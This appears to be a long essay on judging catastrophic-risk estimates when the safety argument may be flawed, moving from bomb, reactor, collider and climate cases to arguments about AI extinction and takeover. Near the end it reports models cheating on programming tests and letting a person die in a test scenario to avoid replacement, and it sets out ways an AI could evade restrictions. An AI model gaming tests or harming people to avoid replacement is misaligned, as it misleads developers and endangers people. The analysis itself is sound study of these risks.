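| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 5% | 1 in 10 | 1% | 4.6% |
| 99% | 1 in 10 | 20% | about 91% |

Model error matters most when the reported figure is extreme. If the figure is close to zero or to certainty, almost any mistake means that the true risk is less extreme. People who argue that AI will almost surely kill everyone therefore need to make the same correction as people who argue that an experiment is almost surely safe. Allowing for model error usually changes an estimate like Carlsmith's 5 per cent less, and could raise or lower it.

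Retractions give a rough lower limit on how often published arguments are badly wrong. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, and researchers estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues suggest estimating P(A) in parts, by asking whether the background theory is adequate (T), whether the model built from it is adequate (M), and whether the calculations are correct (C):

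P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

A calculation error destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues give Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as an example of a failed theory. Kelvin put it at 20 to 40 million years, while the modern figure is about 4.5 billion. They attribute his error to physicists not yet having discovered radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. Geophysicists now think Kelvin's bigger mistake was to assume that heat could not circulate inside the planet, which his former assistant John Perry pointed out in 1895. If so, the failure was in the model rather than the theory, and a critic could find it using the physics of the day.

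Ord and colleagues respond to the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that a pencil has no plausible way of doing so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They also accept that their own argument may be flawed. Even so, a reader who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong, and that a report's estimate should be taken at face value, should still raise the risk in their example from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

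P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is harder to estimate. A flaw in the argument doesn't make the disaster likely, because the conclusion may still be true for other reasons. Nobody has good data on this probability, so the formula replaces a calculated risk with one that is mostly a guess. The formula still shows that a single argument can give only limited reassurance. For more reassurance, people need a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions, which would help more than making the first more precise.

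### Bombs, reactors and colliders

Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, some of the Manhattan Project's physicists worried that the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the atmosphere. Nobody had heated air to such temperatures, but the physicists knew a good deal about how nuclei repel one another and how hot electrons radiate energy. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three of the project's scientists summarised the argument, and the wartime version was probably similar. The scientists compared the energy fusion would add to a patch of hot air with the energy the patch would lose as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at those energies, so they assumed that every collision that brought two nuclei into contact would cause a reaction.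 Even with that assumption, the patch would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature.

The ratio of energy losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at its lowest, but only at around a hundred billion degrees, and no bomb then under consideration could heat a large enough volume of air that much. The scientists still asked for further work because the argument was complex and had a poor experimental basis. Later accounts included a risk of three in a million, but the 1946 report gives a margin of safety but no probability. In 1979 two physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, repeated the calculation and concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could support a self-sustaining nuclear reaction under any circumstances.

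The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb had more experience and still got their forecast badly wrong. They expected the test, on 1 March 1954, to release as much energy as 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of two kinds of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing. According to Ord and colleagues, it contributed most of the energy. The designers had left a reaction out of their model, and nuclear theory itself was not at fault. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

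Bravo's yield was between two and four times what its designers predicted, and an error that large would have more than cancelled a safety margin of 1.6. The ignition argument was still more trustworthy than Bravo's yield prediction. The ignition report used assumptions that exaggerated the danger, so most of its mistakes would have been on the safe side, whereas Bravo's designers were trying to get the yield right and could miss in either direction. The report also considered other reactions that might matter, including those of hydrogen in steam from the sea. Checking for other reactions is the obvious defence against a repeat of Bravo, though it covers only those that somebody has thought of.

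Reactor engineers had plenty of data on the parts of a power station but very little on the accident they feared. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400, was the first full-scale attempt to calculate the risk of a reactor accident from the failure rates of components. Analysts traced the chains of failures that could melt a reactor's core, multiplied the probabilities along each chain, and added up the results. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency pump fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, they will coincide about once in 100,000 years. But if a fire could both break the pipe and disable the pump, they might coincide much more often. The analysts' overall estimate was about one core melt in every 20,000 years of a reactor's operation.

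Before the Reactor Safety Study, Stephen Hanauer, a safety adviser at the agency that then regulated reactors, had asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The American Nuclear Society's history, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes a scathing reception for the report's flawed calculations, incomplete data and unsound comparisons with other risks. The NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study, and the group published *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). According to the NRC, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they believed that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. Lewis said on the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report (*Nuclear Reactors*) that the group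 had nevertheless commended the method.

An industry reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, agreed that the error ranges were too narrow, probably by a factor of 13, but concluded that the study's central estimate was most likely 12 times too high. In March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. American power reactors had by then run for roughly 450 years in total, so the study's rate implied about a 2 per cent chance of at least one core melt. If the industry's factor of 12 applied to core melts, the chance was only about 0.2 per cent. One accident can't establish a rate, but this one made it harder to believe that the study had been too pessimistic. The NRC had already stopped treating the study's overall risk figure as reliable, but it kept the method and now uses such calculations alongside engineers' qualitative judgement.

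The smallest reported probabilities come from risk assessments of particle colliders. Critics of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which opened in 2000, feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Theory alone could not exclude this, but physicists had something close to a record of past cases. Cosmic rays, many with more energy than any collider can produce, have struck the Moon and other bodies for billions of years, and the Moon has survived. An influential analysis used cosmic-ray data to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in its argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the reported risk.

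The argument from survival had a gap, because nobody would be here to discuss it if a strangelet had destroyed the Earth. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. They reasoned that if planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year. Correcting the physicists' argument didn't make the collider look more dangerous. In cases like this one, that is a reason to assign a low value to P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed.

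For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, the main fear was of microscopic black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments in 2008, each intended to hold even if the previous one failed:

1. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made similar ones that stopped inside the Earth long ago, without harming it.
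3. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. No human argument is anywhere near that reliable, so the figure can only describe the risk on the assumption that the physics is right.

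Ord and colleagues thought that the LHC needed more analysis before it started. With 6.5 billion people alive, keeping the expected number of deaths below 1,000 would require P(X|not A)P(not A) to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the probability of disaster given an unsound report would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they doubted that anyone could justify such a low figure without a further argument. A physicist might plausibly answer that a flaw in the reasoning would leave much of the astronomical evidence intact, though this is a judgement rather than a calculation. The LHC began colliding protons in 2009, and its detectors have looked for microscopic black holes without finding any. Their absence from the data is better evidence than survival alone, because people would have lived to record a harmless black hole.

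### Is a useful model of AI extinction too complex to analyse?

Someone modelling an AI takeover has no component failure rates to multiply and no natural precedent to check the model against, as cosmic-ray collisions provided for particle colliders. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) suggest in *Extinction Risks from AI* that any model detailed enough to test the argument for extinction may also be too complicated to analyse.

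A rocket example illustrates what a model needs in order to test an argument. Alice has built a rocket and is sure that it will land on the Moon. Bob replies that the rocket is pointing at the Moon's present position, that the Moon will move, and that the rocket is too slow to get there first. A model can test Bob's argument without being accurate, but it must represent where the rocket is pointing, the Moon's motion, and how long the flight takes. If the Moon in the model stands still, the rocket will land on it, but that result doesn't address Bob's argument. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because a model that meets all of them might still omit the Moon's diameter and so fail to distinguish a hit from a near miss.

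The claim about AI that Kovarik and colleagues examine is that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity". They take no position on whether it is true. The argument for it is that people can't fully specify what they value, that an AI with a badly specified goal has reasons to use almost everything around it as a resource, that humans need their environment to survive, and that a sufficiently powerful AI could get round any restrictions. A model that tests this argument has to meet at least these conditions:

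- Concepts such as "human" and "harm" are not built in as basic elements. A model in which the AI chooses between two actions labelled "help" and "harm" is uninformative.
- The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything in its world.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The AI has some way round its restrictions, such as working through other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions, or using something that its designers didn't know about.

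The modeller must also have tried to represent reality reasonably well. A rigorous result further requires that an outstanding team of experts could find the AI's near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal. Some versions of poker meet this last condition, but the real world does not, although it meets all the others.

The conditions exclude some existing models. One is the market model from LessWrong, in which the AI kills the other traders by setting k to 1, which is much the same as choosing an action labelled "harm". Kovarik and colleagues observe that each condition seems to add complexity, and infer that a model meeting all of them might be beyond analysis, but they don't prove this. One piece of evidence in their favour is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that can be beyond analysis even though the cells live or die according to a few simple rules. Patterns in it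 can copy themselves, which is one of the abilities on the list, and mathematicians have shown that no general procedure can determine whether any given pattern will eventually die out.

However, the requirement to find near-optimal strategies is stricter than many safety questions need. The scientists who ruled out atmospheric ignition showed that a fireball would lose energy faster than it gained it whatever else happened, so they didn't have to work out everything it would do. A similar argument might set a limit on the harm that an AI system with a given amount of computing power and no network access could do, without anyone having to work out its best plan. Nobody has found a convincing limit of this kind for very capable systems, but Kovarik and colleagues don't show that none exists.

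Kovarik and colleagues also allow that researchers could split the question into smaller problems and model each one separately. For example, researchers can study whether existing systems try to get round their restrictions. But the smaller problems may not be independent, just as the failures of a pipe and a pump may not be in the reactor study. Results from today's AI also may not apply to the arbitrarily powerful optimiser in the argument. They add that gathering evidence by experiment may require building more powerful AI, and so increase any risk there is. This concern has less force when companies are building those systems anyway.

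If they are right, the lack of a formal model is little evidence for or against the danger being real, which weakens Cowen's case. It would also be pointless to ask AI companies for a formal proof that their most capable systems are safe, since the proof would need the same kind of model.

### Pindyck against the climate modellers

Climate economists have much better data than people who study AI takeover, and they still disagree about whether their models are any use. An integrated assessment model joins a model of the climate to a model of the economy. Governments have used such models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. When Cowen cited climate change in 2023 as a subject with proper models, he did not mention this dispute, although Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, had covered it in *Robert Pindyck on climate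 change models* (2018). The post quotes Pindyck, an economist at MIT, as saying that "we don't even know the correct equations".

Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, had asked what the models tell us and answered "Very little." In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck, 2015), he summarised his reasons and replied to arguments in the models' defence. His main target is the damage function, which converts warming into lost output. In DICE, the model built by William Nordhaus, it is

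L(T) = 1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²),

where T is the warming in degrees Celsius and L(T) is the share of GDP that remains. Pindyck says that no theory or data supports this equation. To see why its form matters, set π₁ to zero and choose π₂ so that three degrees of warming costs 3 per cent of GDP. Six degrees then costs 11 per cent. If the square is replaced by a cube and the loss at three degrees stays the same, six degrees costs 20 per cent. Evidence from mild warming can't show which is right, and Pindyck thinks that the possibility of a catastrophe is the main reason for a strict climate policy.

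The results also depend heavily on the discount rate, which reduces the value of future losses. A thousand dollars of damage in a hundred years counts as about $370 today at a rate of 1 per cent, but less than $8 at 5 per cent. Nordhaus used a fairly high rate and estimated the social cost of carbon at $11 a ton. Nicholas Stern used a low one, and the policies he recommended implied a cost of more than $200 a ton. Pindyck argues that anyone who has chosen a discount rate hardly needs the model, and that a modeller can get almost any answer by choosing the inputs.

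Climate modellers often deal with uncertainty as Jones did, by running a model many times on randomly drawn inputs. Pindyck thinks this achieves nothing when the input ranges are as arbitrary as the equation. He took three plausible distributions for future warming, gave them the same mean and variance, and got very different answers for how much people should pay to prevent it. He worries that policymakers will mistake the output for science, as he says the public did with the computer models behind *The Limits to Growth* in the 1970s.

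Pindyck would rather ask experts directly about the outcomes that matter. They might see a 20 per cent chance that climate change will cut GDP in fifty years' time by 10 per cent, a 10 per cent chance of a 30 per cent cut and a 5 per cent chance of a 50 per cent cut, for an expected loss of 7.5 per cent. They would also estimate how far emissions must fall to avoid those outcomes. Dividing the present value of the avoided losses by the total reduction in emissions gives an average cost per ton. He admits that this is also a model, but readers can see everything in it.

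Pindyck (*The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, 2018) tried the approach on 6,833 researchers with highly cited work on climate change. Only about 9 per cent gave usable answers. Economists' answers implied a cost of around $170 a ton and climate scientists' answers $300 or more, compared with the US government's figure of about $40. When Pindyck removed outliers and kept only the respondents who were confident in their probabilities, the implied cost fell to between $80 and $100. He acknowledges that this wasn't a full expert elicitation, which would normally involve interviews to check that people understood the questions. Individual answers differed so much that he declined to draw a single estimate from them. His method reveals the disagreement, but the experts, like the modellers, had no experience of a climate catastrophe.

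Metcalf and Stock (2015), in *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, defend the models on practical grounds. American agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, so they need a figure for the harm done by carbon, and refusing to give one amounts to using zero. In 2008 a federal appeals court rejected new fuel-economy standards partly for this reason, saying the value of cutting emissions was "certainly not zero". Metcalf and Stock want an estimate that outsiders can reproduce, that experts review, and that the government updates regularly. They doubt that a panel of experts could meet these requirements, especially if its members could not use the models. "Excel is OK, DICE is not?" they ask. This last objection does not apply to Pindyck's 2015 proposal, which lets experts form their opinions however they like, including with the models.

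Metcalf and Stock are more persuasive when they argue that the models can improve. Economists are using weather records to measure how heat affects crops, health and productivity, which should gradually make damage functions less arbitrary. They also find striking differences between the three models the government used, so the choice of model seems to matter more than Pindyck says. But Metcalf and Stock concede that the models don't yet deal properly with catastrophes, and they don't expect the argument over discount rates to end soon. Their defence is therefore stronger for moderate warming than for the unprecedented outcomes Pindyck cares about most.

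Other economists have looked for a position in between. Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, separates models that follow particular effects in detail from those that combine all the effects into a cost of carbon. Pindyck's criticism applies mostly to the second kind. An earlier paper by Weyant is titled *Economic Models Provide Insights Not Numbers*, and Pindyck also accepts that the models are useful for teaching and organising one's thoughts. Howard and Sylvan (2016) propose using experts' answers to set values in the models rather than to replace the models.

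In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency raised its central estimate of the social cost of carbon to $190 a ton, using newer research on damages and a discount rate of 2 per cent instead of 3. This is close to the $170 implied by economists' answers to Pindyck's survey. The agreement only weakly supports either method, because much of the increase came from the lower discount rate, and climate observations cannot show which rate is correct.

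## What an argument without numbers can establish

A prose argument can be logically rigorous, and a reader can check its logic without any data. Many arguments about speculative risks contain no figures, whereas Pindyck's survey of climate experts produced figures that other economists could dispute. Critics often dismiss arguments without figures as storytelling, and some are little more than that.

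A reader can separate an argument from its style by rewriting it as premises and a conclusion, without any stories or comparisons. If every premise still has a reason behind it, the stories were only illustrations, but if a premise is left without support, a story had taken the place of evidence. Readers may find the story persuasive in either case, for psychological reasons unrelated to the premises.

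### Deduction, analogy, possibility and classification

A valid deduction guarantees its conclusion if the premises are true, so any doubt has to be about the premises. Suppose each of the three premises in the case against releasing the plastic-eating bacterium is 95 per cent likely. The chance that all three are true is then between 85 and 95 per cent. It can't exceed the chance of any one premise, and the three doubts of 5 per cent can't add up to more than 15. If each premise is only 65 per cent likely, the three doubts of 35 per cent add up to more than 100, so the guaranteed minimum is zero. A deduction can therefore justify near-certainty only if every premise is nearly certain.

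An analogy supports a conclusion only as far as the two cases share whatever caused the outcome. Zebra mussels reached the Great Lakes in ships' ballast water in the 1980s and clogged water pipes across the region. Their arrival is decent evidence that ships could carry the bacterium into harbours, but not that the strain digests pipes, because the mussels only blocked them.

One good example is enough to show that something is possible. If the strain digested a single metre of cable in a laboratory, that would prove that it can digest cable, but not how often it would. Bostrom (2012) makes this kind of argument about AI, holding that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, a very intelligent AI would not have to be kind, but his argument doesn't establish which goals a real one would have.

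A classification sorts every possible case into a category. Anyone who brings the bacterium ashore does so either on purpose or by accident, so a safety plan that covers only accidents is incomplete, even if nobody ever tries to bring it ashore on purpose.

### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The best-known prose case for extinction from AI is Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Without its stories, the central argument is roughly this:

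1. A superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would pursue long-term goals persistently.
2. Its developers could not choose those goals, and the ones it ended up with would almost certainly not include keeping people alive.
3. It could achieve most such goals better by taking resources that people need and by stopping people from interfering.
4. It would succeed, because it would be far more capable than everyone opposing it.
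5. Developers could not find and fix the problem in time, because their methods would have to work on the first AI able to win.
6. So if anyone builds such an AI, everyone dies.

The logic is sound enough, so the dispute is about the premises. MIRI's *The Problem*, from the institute where both men work, makes much the same case with fewer parables. For premise 1, it uses the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about winning but changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them. MIRI argues that any long and difficult task takes the same persistence, so companies that want AI to do such tasks will produce AI that has it. For premise 4, it points out that Go programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one in about a year, and that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. These facts are accurate, but success at a game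 with fixed rules may not carry over to a war with humanity, which would have none.

Premise 2 relies most on stories. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay from the AI company Mechanize, counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens watching the Earth in the chapter that defends the premise, and more than 1,400 words about an invented company, Galvanic, that trains an AI called Mink. The main support for the premise is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people came to want sweet and fatty food, and eventually they invented ice cream. Similarly, training that rewards an AI for helpfulness might leave it wanting something else that merely accompanied helpfulness during training.

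The analogy shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another. Premise 2 also requires the new goals to be lethal in nearly every case. *The problem* argues for this by saying that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. But developers don't pick goals at random. Thorstad made the same objection to drawing conclusions from the power-seeking theorems.

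One of the book's three parts tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that defeats humanity. The story gives an example to readers who can't imagine how an AI could win, but it can't show that one would, because Yudkowsky and Soares decide what happens.

Even sympathetic readers have noticed the gaps in the argument. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review, recommends the first two parts as the best available introduction for a general audience, but the reviewer remained unpersuaded because the book leaves crucial counterarguments unanswered. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains of examples that don't quite make sense and premises that the book doesn't fully explain. These complaints matter more because the conclusion is so confident. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. To get such a figure from this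 argument alone, a reader would need to be more than 90 per cent sure of each premise, including the one supported by the ice cream example.

### Is the argument unfalsifiable?

Mechanize builds training environments that teach AI models to do skilled work, and its founders want AI to automate the whole economy. They would probably lose their business if governments followed the book's advice, and their essay opens by mentioning critics who think their work will destroy the world. Their interest is a reason to check their facts carefully, but it doesn't affect whether evolution is a good analogy for training. MIRI also has an interest, since it depends on donations.

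A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper thought falsifiability distinguished science from other kinds of belief. The book's title is falsifiable in the literal sense, since it would be false if somebody built a superintelligence with today's methods and people were still alive years later. But Barnett and colleagues call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable", objecting that it makes no testable predictions about the weaker systems that come first, so nobody can check it in time.

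Barnett and colleagues' main example is the friendliness of today's chatbots, which millions of people use every day without catching them plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies trained the chatbots to sound friendly, so the chatbots would sound that way whatever their goals were. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would make a colleague's home-made cookies suspicious, because a poisoner would also seem friendly when offering them.

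The reply depends on people already knowing that a given colleague is very unlikely to be a poisoner. Office workers have eaten one another's baking for generations, and very few have died from it. Nobody has a similar record for AI systems powerful enough to succeed in killing people. S.K., who answered the essay point by point on LessWrong, adds that no existing model could take over the world or survive without people, so even a hostile one would have nothing to gain by trying.

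Still, an online appendix to the book lists six kinds of bad behaviour by AI models, which Yudkowsky and Soares say look just like what their theory predicts. By Bayes' rule, if bad behaviour makes a theory more probable, good behaviour must make it at least slightly less probable. Their confidence should therefore fall a little with each year in which models become more capable and behave better, and rise with each year of worsening behaviour. To that extent the theory is open to evidence after all, though they haven't said how much any particular result would change their confidence.

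The demand for early predictions also applies to optimists. Someone who expects AI to become vastly more capable, misbehave now and then, and turn out fine could make the same forecasts for next year as Yudkowsky and Soares. In that case, next year's events can't show who is right. Neither side should be very confident, and their book is much more confident than most of its opponents.

Barnett and colleagues also say that the six kinds of behaviour, which include blackmail, flattery and antisemitism, count against the claim that AI has alien drives, because all six are recognisably human. A commenter under a repost of their essay calls the question of alien preferences a red herring, because a selfish human with superhuman intelligence would be dangerous too. That seems right, since Premise 2 requires only that the AI's goals leave out people's survival, as many human goals have.

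Barnett and colleagues' objection to the evolution analogy is more damaging. Modern AI training uses gradient descent, which slightly adjusts every connection in a network to reduce its errors. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Barnett and colleagues think gradient descent is closer to the way a brain learns, and that upbringing shapes people fairly predictably. Children raised where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, usually grow up to condemn it. S.K. responds that societies have condemned extramarital sex just as firmly, with less success. Both examples show that training influences behaviour without fully controlling it. Developers may therefore have much more control than evolution had, which makes "almost certainly" in premise 2 hard to defend.

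Barnett and colleagues also reject premise 5. Aeroplanes and electricity became safer because engineers kept finding and fixing faults, and they expect AI to pass through a long middle period in which it can resist control in some situations but not others. They compare AI at this stage to Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which can't conquer the world. The usual reply is that, however gradual the progress, there will still be a first AI that could win, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to dragons, which will roast their masters once grown, whether they grew quickly or slowly. This analogy provides no evidence about AI. The disagreement depends on how well fixes carry over from one generation of AI to the next, which researchers can study.

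### Which premises people can test now

Cheating on programming tasks is relevant to premise 2. In 2025 users and researchers found that some models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, regularly passed a program's tests without writing a program that worked. The models' developers wanted working software, but training had taught the models to satisfy the tests. This supports the claim that developers don't fully control what a model learns to pursue. It is much weaker evidence that a model's goals would be lethal. Barnett and colleagues accept such cheating as a real and continuing risk without accepting the rest of the argument.

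Another 2025 finding bears on premise 3. Anthropic's researchers wrote a fictional scenario in which a model could avoid being replaced by letting a person die, and models from several companies did so. This shows that a model trained to be helpful can do such a thing. The researchers designed the scenario to give the models few good options, so the result does not indicate how often models would do something similar in ordinary use.

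Researchers can test premise 1 by checking whether models that are better at long tasks also work harder to get round obstacles. MIRI thinks they do, and cites the greater tenacity of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before answering. To test premise 5, researchers could record which kinds of misbehaviour developers fixed in one generation of models and check whether they return in subtler forms in the next. If the fixes keep working as models improve, the premise will look less plausible. Nobody can safely test premise 4, that a superintelligence would win.

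### Rigour without prediction

Gowers describes the debate as layers, with the objections that occur to everyone at first at the bottom, the standard rejoinders above them, then the replies to those rejoinders, and so on. He admits that until recently his own objections all came from the bottom layer. In January 2025 he spent three hours recording a conversation with Yudkowsky, in which he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. The recording never appeared, and he suspects this was partly because he had nothing new to offer.

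An old objection to arguments about AI risk is that AI systems don't want anything. MIRI replies that an AI can steer towards an outcome without having anything like human desires, as the chess program Stockfish does. An opponent can reply that programmers gave Stockfish its objective, while a chatbot has no single objective and mostly continues text. MIRI's defenders can answer that companies now train chatbots to complete long tasks, which gives them something closer to an objective. By then the argument has moved from the meaning of "want" to the effects of a particular kind of training, which researchers can investigate.

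An argument of this sort lets people find out whether others have already answered their objection. It doesn't yield a forecast, and Gowers says he is far too uncertain to recommend a particular view of the risk. It also doesn't show who is right, because the person who speaks last may just have more free time. Gowers says he avoided the subject for so long because he worried that if he came to believe in a 30 per cent chance of extinction within five years, he would be obliged to do something about it. Some people may stay at the bottom layer for the same reason.

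In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify the ways AI could lead to omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. They wanted to answer people who hear that AI could cause extinction and ask, "But how?" They first sort scenarios by whether anyone intended the killing, then sort the intentional ones by who intended it. This gives five categories, and they tell a story for each.

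| Who intended to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and the electorate, solar panels replace farmland, and people starve |
| States | Armies program their drones to retaliate automatically, and small border violations escalate into a world war |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a disease, hoping to bargain with its private vaccine |
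| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until nothing goes wrong |
| AI itself | A social media AI obtains the code of a more general system, and the two take over and later use people as raw material |

The categories cover every case because a killing is either intended or not, and Critch and Tsimerman assign any case that fits two categories to the earlier one. They use "intended" broadly, as the law of murder does, so an army that means to kill some people and ends up killing everyone counts as having intended it. They acknowledge that the scheme leaves out extinction through a slow decline in births, because it covers only killing.

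The stories are not forecasts, and no probabilities are given for them. In the first, humanoid robots begin to fill the streets in 2027 and make up perhaps 2 per cent of the human-shaped figures in big cities. Whether this happens doesn't affect how good the classification is.

The scheme is useful mainly for showing that an argument addresses only some of the risks. Proof that AI systems will never have goals of their own would deal with the last row of the table and perhaps part of the first. A way to make AI obey its owners perfectly would do nothing about owners who want to kill people. But a scheme can cover every possibility without making any of them plausible. Anyone could divide the ways in which teapots might end civilisation into deliberate and accidental, for example. The plausibility has to come from the stories, and each of them depends on a long series of invented events.

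### Holding sceptics to the same standard

Sceptics also argue without numbers, usually in newspapers and interviews rather than journals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) rewrites three of the sceptics' arguments as premises. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so this analysis comes from an interested party too.

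The distraction argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, such talk attracts investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, and leads companies and politicians to concentrate on the future. They find little evidence for any of these effects. The success of ChatGPT, for example, is a simpler explanation for the investment. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what one would expect if the argument were right. But one governor's decisions don't prove much, and Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are likely, so the argument is unproven rather than refuted.

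According to the human frailty argument, AI can threaten humanity only through human carelessness, greed or malice. People already have good reasons to guard against those failings, the argument goes, so they have little need to study AI takeovers separately. A critic might describe a case where many researchers each act sensibly but their results combine into something dangerous. A defender can reply that failing to foresee the combination was also a human failing. That reply saves the premise by making it true of every accident with any technology, so it no longer helps anyone decide what to study. Barnett and colleagues similarly accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of stretching a theory until it fits whatever happens.

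According to the checkpoints argument, people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. They can decline to build it, keep it away from weapons, or turn it off. Steven Pinker gave the shortest version in a book, where his advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one". Scott Alexander later challenged Pinker in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). As reconstructed, the argument shows that people could prevent a disaster, but it is reassuring only if they would. They would have to recognise the danger and agree to stop, and Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading laboratory joined the pause in 2023.

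They are less convincing about the checkpoints that come after somebody has built a superintelligence. They say that it could hack its way to weapons, copy itself to other computers, and make itself too useful to switch off. They support this mostly by defining a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. But a definition can't establish how much such a system could do against people who controlled its electricity supply. Their claim repeats premise 4 of the Yudkowsky–Soares argument without adding evidence for it.

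### Drexler and Smalley on molecular assemblers

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecular assemblers, machines that would build almost anything by guiding molecules into place with atomic precision. He also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley replied in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) introduced four letters in which the two men debated whether assemblers were possible.

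Smalley originally objected that an assembler would need tiny fingers to hold every atom in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that he had never proposed any fingers. Assemblers would position whole molecules, which hold their own atoms together, and enzymes already do chemistry without fingers. Smalley replied that enzymes work only in water, so an assembler that used them could make flesh and wood but not steel or silicon. Drexler then said that his machines would contain no enzymes. They would be more like factories, with computers, conveyor belts and positioning arms that bring molecules together in a controlled way.

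Smalley's last letter compared this to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He wrote that the molecules would usually react in the wrong way, and that the list of reactions that worked reliably would be "a very, very short list". He took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a sign that Drexler privately agreed with him. He also described reading essays by Houston schoolchildren who were frightened of nanobots, and told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

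Smalley's complaint about frightened children was irrelevant to the chemistry, as was Drexler's warning that neglecting the technology would amount to unilateral disarmament. Smalley's claim about water was wrong as he stated it, because chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water. In a 2004 letter, reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that no scientist he knew of would endorse the claim. Refuting it removes one objection to Drexler's machines but doesn't show that they would work.

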